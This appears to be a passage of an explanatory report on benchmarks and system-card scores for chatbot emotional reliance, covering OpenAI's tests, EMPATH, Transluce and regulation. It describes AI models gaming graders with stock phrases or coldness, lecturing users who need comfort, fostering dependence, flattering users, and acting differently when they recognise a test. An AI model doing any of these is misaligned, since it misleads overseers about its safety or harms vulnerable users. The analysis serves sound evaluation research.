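| | Comfort | Independence | Comfort counts for half | Comfort counts for a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Chatbot B | 50 | 80 | 65 | 72.5 |

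Chatbot A scores higher than B if comfort has more than 40% of the weight, and lower if it has less. No experiment can determine the right weight, because it depends on how much loneliness one is willing to accept to prevent a case of dependence.

Weighting all metrics equally is also a choice, and it can hide a serious failure on one of them. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores emotional-support chatbots from 1 to 10 on 19 metrics. One is "dependency fostering", which measures whether the chatbot encourages unhealthy emotional dependence. In a plain average, it counts as much as keeping to the user's language. A chatbot that fell from 10 to 1 on dependency would lose only 0.47 points overall, less than the 0.74 points that separated the first and third of the three models tested. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum score for each metric, so that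 a high score on language cannot make up for encouraging unhealthy dependence.

### OpenAI's test of emotional reliance

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5, describes the test. The tested model replies to difficult conversations, and a second language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The score is the share of replies that follow the policy.

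On more than 1,000 such conversations, OpenAI scored its new GPT-5 model at 97% and the August version at 50%. The improvement is probably real, but this comparison may exaggerate it. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so a different model would probably score higher even if it were no better overall.

Two other comparisons showed smaller improvements. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced replies that fell short of its policy on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use, compared with about 95% on the test. Mental health clinicians who rated replies to challenging conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

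Across all the mental health topics in the exercise, clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement if they rejected half of the replies, and 68% if they rejected a fifth. The 97% is the share of replies that a language model judged to comply with OpenAI's policy, not the share that experts would approve of.

Later system cards show what happened to the measure:

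| Card | What the test scored | Emotional reliance scores |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Last reply in a fixed conversation | GPT-5 (August) 0.507, GPT-5 (October) 0.976 |
| November 2025 | Last reply in a fixed conversation | GPT-5 (August) 0.688, GPT-5 (October) 0.986, GPT-5.1 Instant 0.945 |
| July 2026 | Every reply to a simulated user | GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.857, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.985, GPT-5.5 0.915, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.953 |
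| August 2026 | Every reply to a simulated user | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) 0.989, GPT-5.6 Sol (August) 0.961 |

The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in one OpenAI system card and 0.688 in the next, sixteen days later. The model was the same, so the conversations or the grading must have changed. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. Comparisons within a card are more informative because all the models are given the same test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the rate of bad replies rose from 1.4% for the October GPT-5 model to 5.5% for its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI released the new model and said it was investigating. Its cards refer to a "safety bar" but give no pass mark for emotional reliance, so an outsider cannot tell what score would have stopped a release.

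### Tests with simulated users

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that a simulated user responds to whatever the model says, so each conversation can develop differently. This partly answers the old complaint that safety tests are static.

The score is now the share of all the model's replies that comply with policy, which makes small differences look unimportant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, gives 0.989 for the previous default model and 0.961 for its replacement. If each reply in a 20-reply conversation is independently and equally likely to break the policy, the chance of at least one violation is 20% for the old model and 55% for the new one. If violations cluster, the same 0.961 could come from a model that complies fully in 96 conversations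 out of 100 and breaks the policy in almost every reply of the other four. Publishing the share of conversations with any violation, and the scores of the worst conversations, would help readers distinguish between these two patterns.

OpenAI describes the two models as largely comparable on emotional reliance and reports a statistically significant decline only for self-harm. If it used the conventional 5% level, the emotional reliance test must have been fairly small, because about 240 independent replies per model would have made the drop from 0.989 to 0.961 significant. Replies within a conversation are not independent, so the actual number of replies may be much larger, but the card gives no sample size or margin of error for these scores.

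The test results also do not always match what OpenAI sees in live use. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, the emotional reliance score fell from 0.812 to 0.785, while early measurements of real conversations showed an improvement in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. In August 2026, the self-harm score fell, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. The offline tests concentrate on extreme cases, which are so rare in live traffic that an increase can be hard to detect, so finding no increase there is not very reassuring.

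OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in emotional reliance, both in conversations with simulated users and in separate tests for users under 18. The simulated-user tests appear again in October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI published its latest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. To show whether ChatGPT has become safer over the year, OpenAI would have to run one fixed version of the test on every model since GPT-5.

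The October cards also list a newer benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on crises, but this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. It is therefore more likely to include someone like the man whose friends ignored him at dinner, who is not having an emergency.

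### What independent tests add

OpenAI chooses its own conversations, policy and grader, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. In one such test, EMPATH, a language model plays a person seeking help. A second model, from a different company, grades the whole conversation and must quote evidence for each score. Chacón Sartori built EMPATH in Mexican Spanish and US English, and reports results for the Spanish version.

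The three models tested had similar averages, from 8.05 to 8.79 out of 10, but differed by up to six points on individual metrics. Their ranking also depended on the grading method. Chacón Sartori had the same judge re-mark the same conversations using five pass-or-fail questions for each metric instead of one general mark. The average fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and Claude Opus 4.7 overtook GPT-5.5 to finish first.

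Chance had a large effect too. When Chacón Sartori ran the whole test five times, even the most consistent model's score for offering crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. The main comparison used only one conversation per metric for each model, so each model's score for dependency fostering depends on a single chat. If a buyer chose a chatbot that scored 9 over one that scored 6, repeating the test might reverse their order.

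Clinicians have not provided a firm standard for checking the AI judge. In a preliminary study, two psychologists read pairs of conversations and chose the one they preferred in each. They agreed with each other 47% of the time, while the judge agreed with one of them 76% of the time and with the other 60%. Each figure is based on only 15 to 21 comparisons, so the evidence is weak.

In 2026, the research organisation Transluce ran a much larger test, simulating more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises. To make the simulated users more realistic, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for support. It also studied how consumer apps differ from the versions most testers can reach. This matters because a developer can add warnings,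 filters and reminders to an app that are not part of the model. The evaluation covers suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, but not dependence.

A model can improve on its developer's tests while another organisation still judges the product unacceptable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor in all six of its categories for users under 18. A month later, the child safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The two results are compatible because OpenAI compared one model with another, while Common Sense Media compared a product with its own standard. Parents deciding whether to let a child use the product need to know whether it meets a standard, but they also need to know why the standard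 was set at that level.

### Do the scores predict what happens to users?

All these tests score what a model writes. A simulated user cannot lose sleep or stop seeing friends, so a perfect score shows only that the model avoided certain replies. OpenAI's live measurements also count undesirable replies, and its cards do not report whether people who used a higher-scoring model became less dependent. Chacón Sartori leaves clinical validity to later work. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, which concluded that it remains unclear how problems such as sycophancy affect users.

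The UK trial comes closest to testing whether such scores predict harm. Separation distress peaked at moderate warmth, so a benchmark that deducted points for every sign of warmth would have wrongly ranked the warmer of the two warm models as worse.

Sycophancy has somewhat better support as a warning sign, because experiments have linked it to effects on users' relationships. But those studies compared chatbots that researchers had made flattering or critical. They do not show that a model scoring 0.96 on a safety test leaves its users better off than one scoring 0.93.

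Researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict who withdraws from friends by randomly assigning people to ten chatbots with a wide range of scores and following them for some months. The number of chatbots would limit the study as much as the number of people. With ten chatbots, the correlation between benchmark score and average outcome would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and with five, 0.88. Testing several versions of one open model, each trained to a different score, would be cheaper and would keep everything else about the chatbots the same.

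### How a good score can lose its meaning

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The same can happen to a test score when a developer trains a model to raise it. In one reply that OpenAI published as an example of good behaviour, the chatbot tells a user who prefers AI to real people that it is there to add to the good things people provide, not to replace them. Such a sentence is sensible once, but a model could learn to attach it to any emotional message. The man from the dinner would read every evening that he deserves connection with others, just after the model had agreed that his friends had treated him badly. He would soon stop noticing the sentence, and the grader might still pass every reply.

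A model could also score well by becoming cold. Judging by the UK trial, a company that replaced a warm model with a cold one could truthfully report a fall in attachment without improving anyone's emotional health. Some users might be worse off, such as a housebound person who found the old version comforting. If that person leaves the service because of the change, their disappointment will not appear in the next survey of users.

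Developers can partly guard against this by also measuring the opposite failure. EMPATH includes a metric for excessive caution, and OpenAI checks whether its models refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. An equivalent test for emotional reliance would use people with an ordinary need for comfort, such as someone whose dog has just died, and mark the model down for lecturing them about making friends.

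On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, a model can gain points by writing more, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5 on raw scores, 64.2 to 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters against 2,904. OpenAI now corrects this distortion by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which puts GPT-5 ahead, 57.7 to 50.9. A similar deduction for repeated stock phrases might make tests of emotional reliance harder to game, although developers would first have to detect the phrases.

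Keeping some test material out of training also helps. When OpenAI tests a model's resistance to malicious prompts, it takes half the prompts from an attacking model that it did not use to create training data. A model that did much worse on that half would probably have learned the particular attacks rather than a general defence. The company could do the same with simulated lonely users by having an outside group write half of them.

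A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The GPT-6 Astra card lists this as a limitation of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. It does not report the same problem for emotional reliance, but a model might easily recognise a simulated user who declares their devotion in every message.

### Why use imperfect metrics now?

The best argument for these tests is that products change faster than researchers can study them. A four-week trial that started when GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July 2026 would have ended on 6 August, the day OpenAI put an updated version into ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in September that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If developers waited for year-long studies before testing for emotional reliance, those people would use models that nobody had tested for it.

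Some replies are also unacceptable whatever the studies find. A company does not need a trial to decide that its chatbot should not tell a 14-year-old that it loves her more than her parents do. In such cases, the reply itself is what the company needs to prevent, and a test of replies measures that directly. Whether the test predicts later harm matters mainly for borderline behaviour, such as affectionate language between an adult and a companion chatbot that the adult chose for that purpose.

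A developer can use a score to notice that something has changed, even if the score has no proven link to harm. GPT-5.5 scored 0.915, down from GPT-5.4's 0.985, which means the rate of bad replies rose from 1.5% to 8.5%. That increase is a good reason to read the failed conversations before going further, and a false alarm would take up only some staff time.

One objection to using these scores as safety metrics is that people tend to trust a number more than they should. A company may present a score of 97% as proof of safety, or stop funding research on users because it already has a metric. This is a real danger, but it comes from treating the score as a certificate. Developers could reduce it without a better test by publishing the sample sizes, the failed replies and the rule they use to decide whether a model is good enough.

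### What the law requires companies to measure

Laws on companion chatbots mostly set rules for what companies must do and include little on measuring relational harm. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not require them to measure dependence, loneliness or withdrawal from other people.

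Referral counts will be difficult to interpret. If one company reports 50,000 referrals and another 5,000, the first may have more users, more users at risk, better detection, or a chatbot that shows a helpline number whenever someone writes that they are tired. The law does not require companies to report how many users they have, so the public cannot turn the counts into rates. A company that wanted to look safe could also lower its count by detecting fewer people in danger.

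China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules on human-like AI services published in December 2025. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, step in when someone shows extreme emotions or signs of addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft did not specify a questionnaire, classifier or cut-off, so one provider could count hours of use, another could count declarations of love, and both could say they had assessed dependence. The duty would also encourage companies to analyse very private conversations, using methods that may be wrong about most of the people they flag.

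Courts may examine these measurements more closely than regulators do. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a California court had combined several mental health-related cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. If lawyers obtain a company's internal test results, they can ask what it knew about a model before releasing it. That could push companies to test more carefully, but it could also discourage them from running tests whose results they would not want to explain to a jury. If the law required companies to run and publish a standard test, they could no longer protect themselves by not testing.
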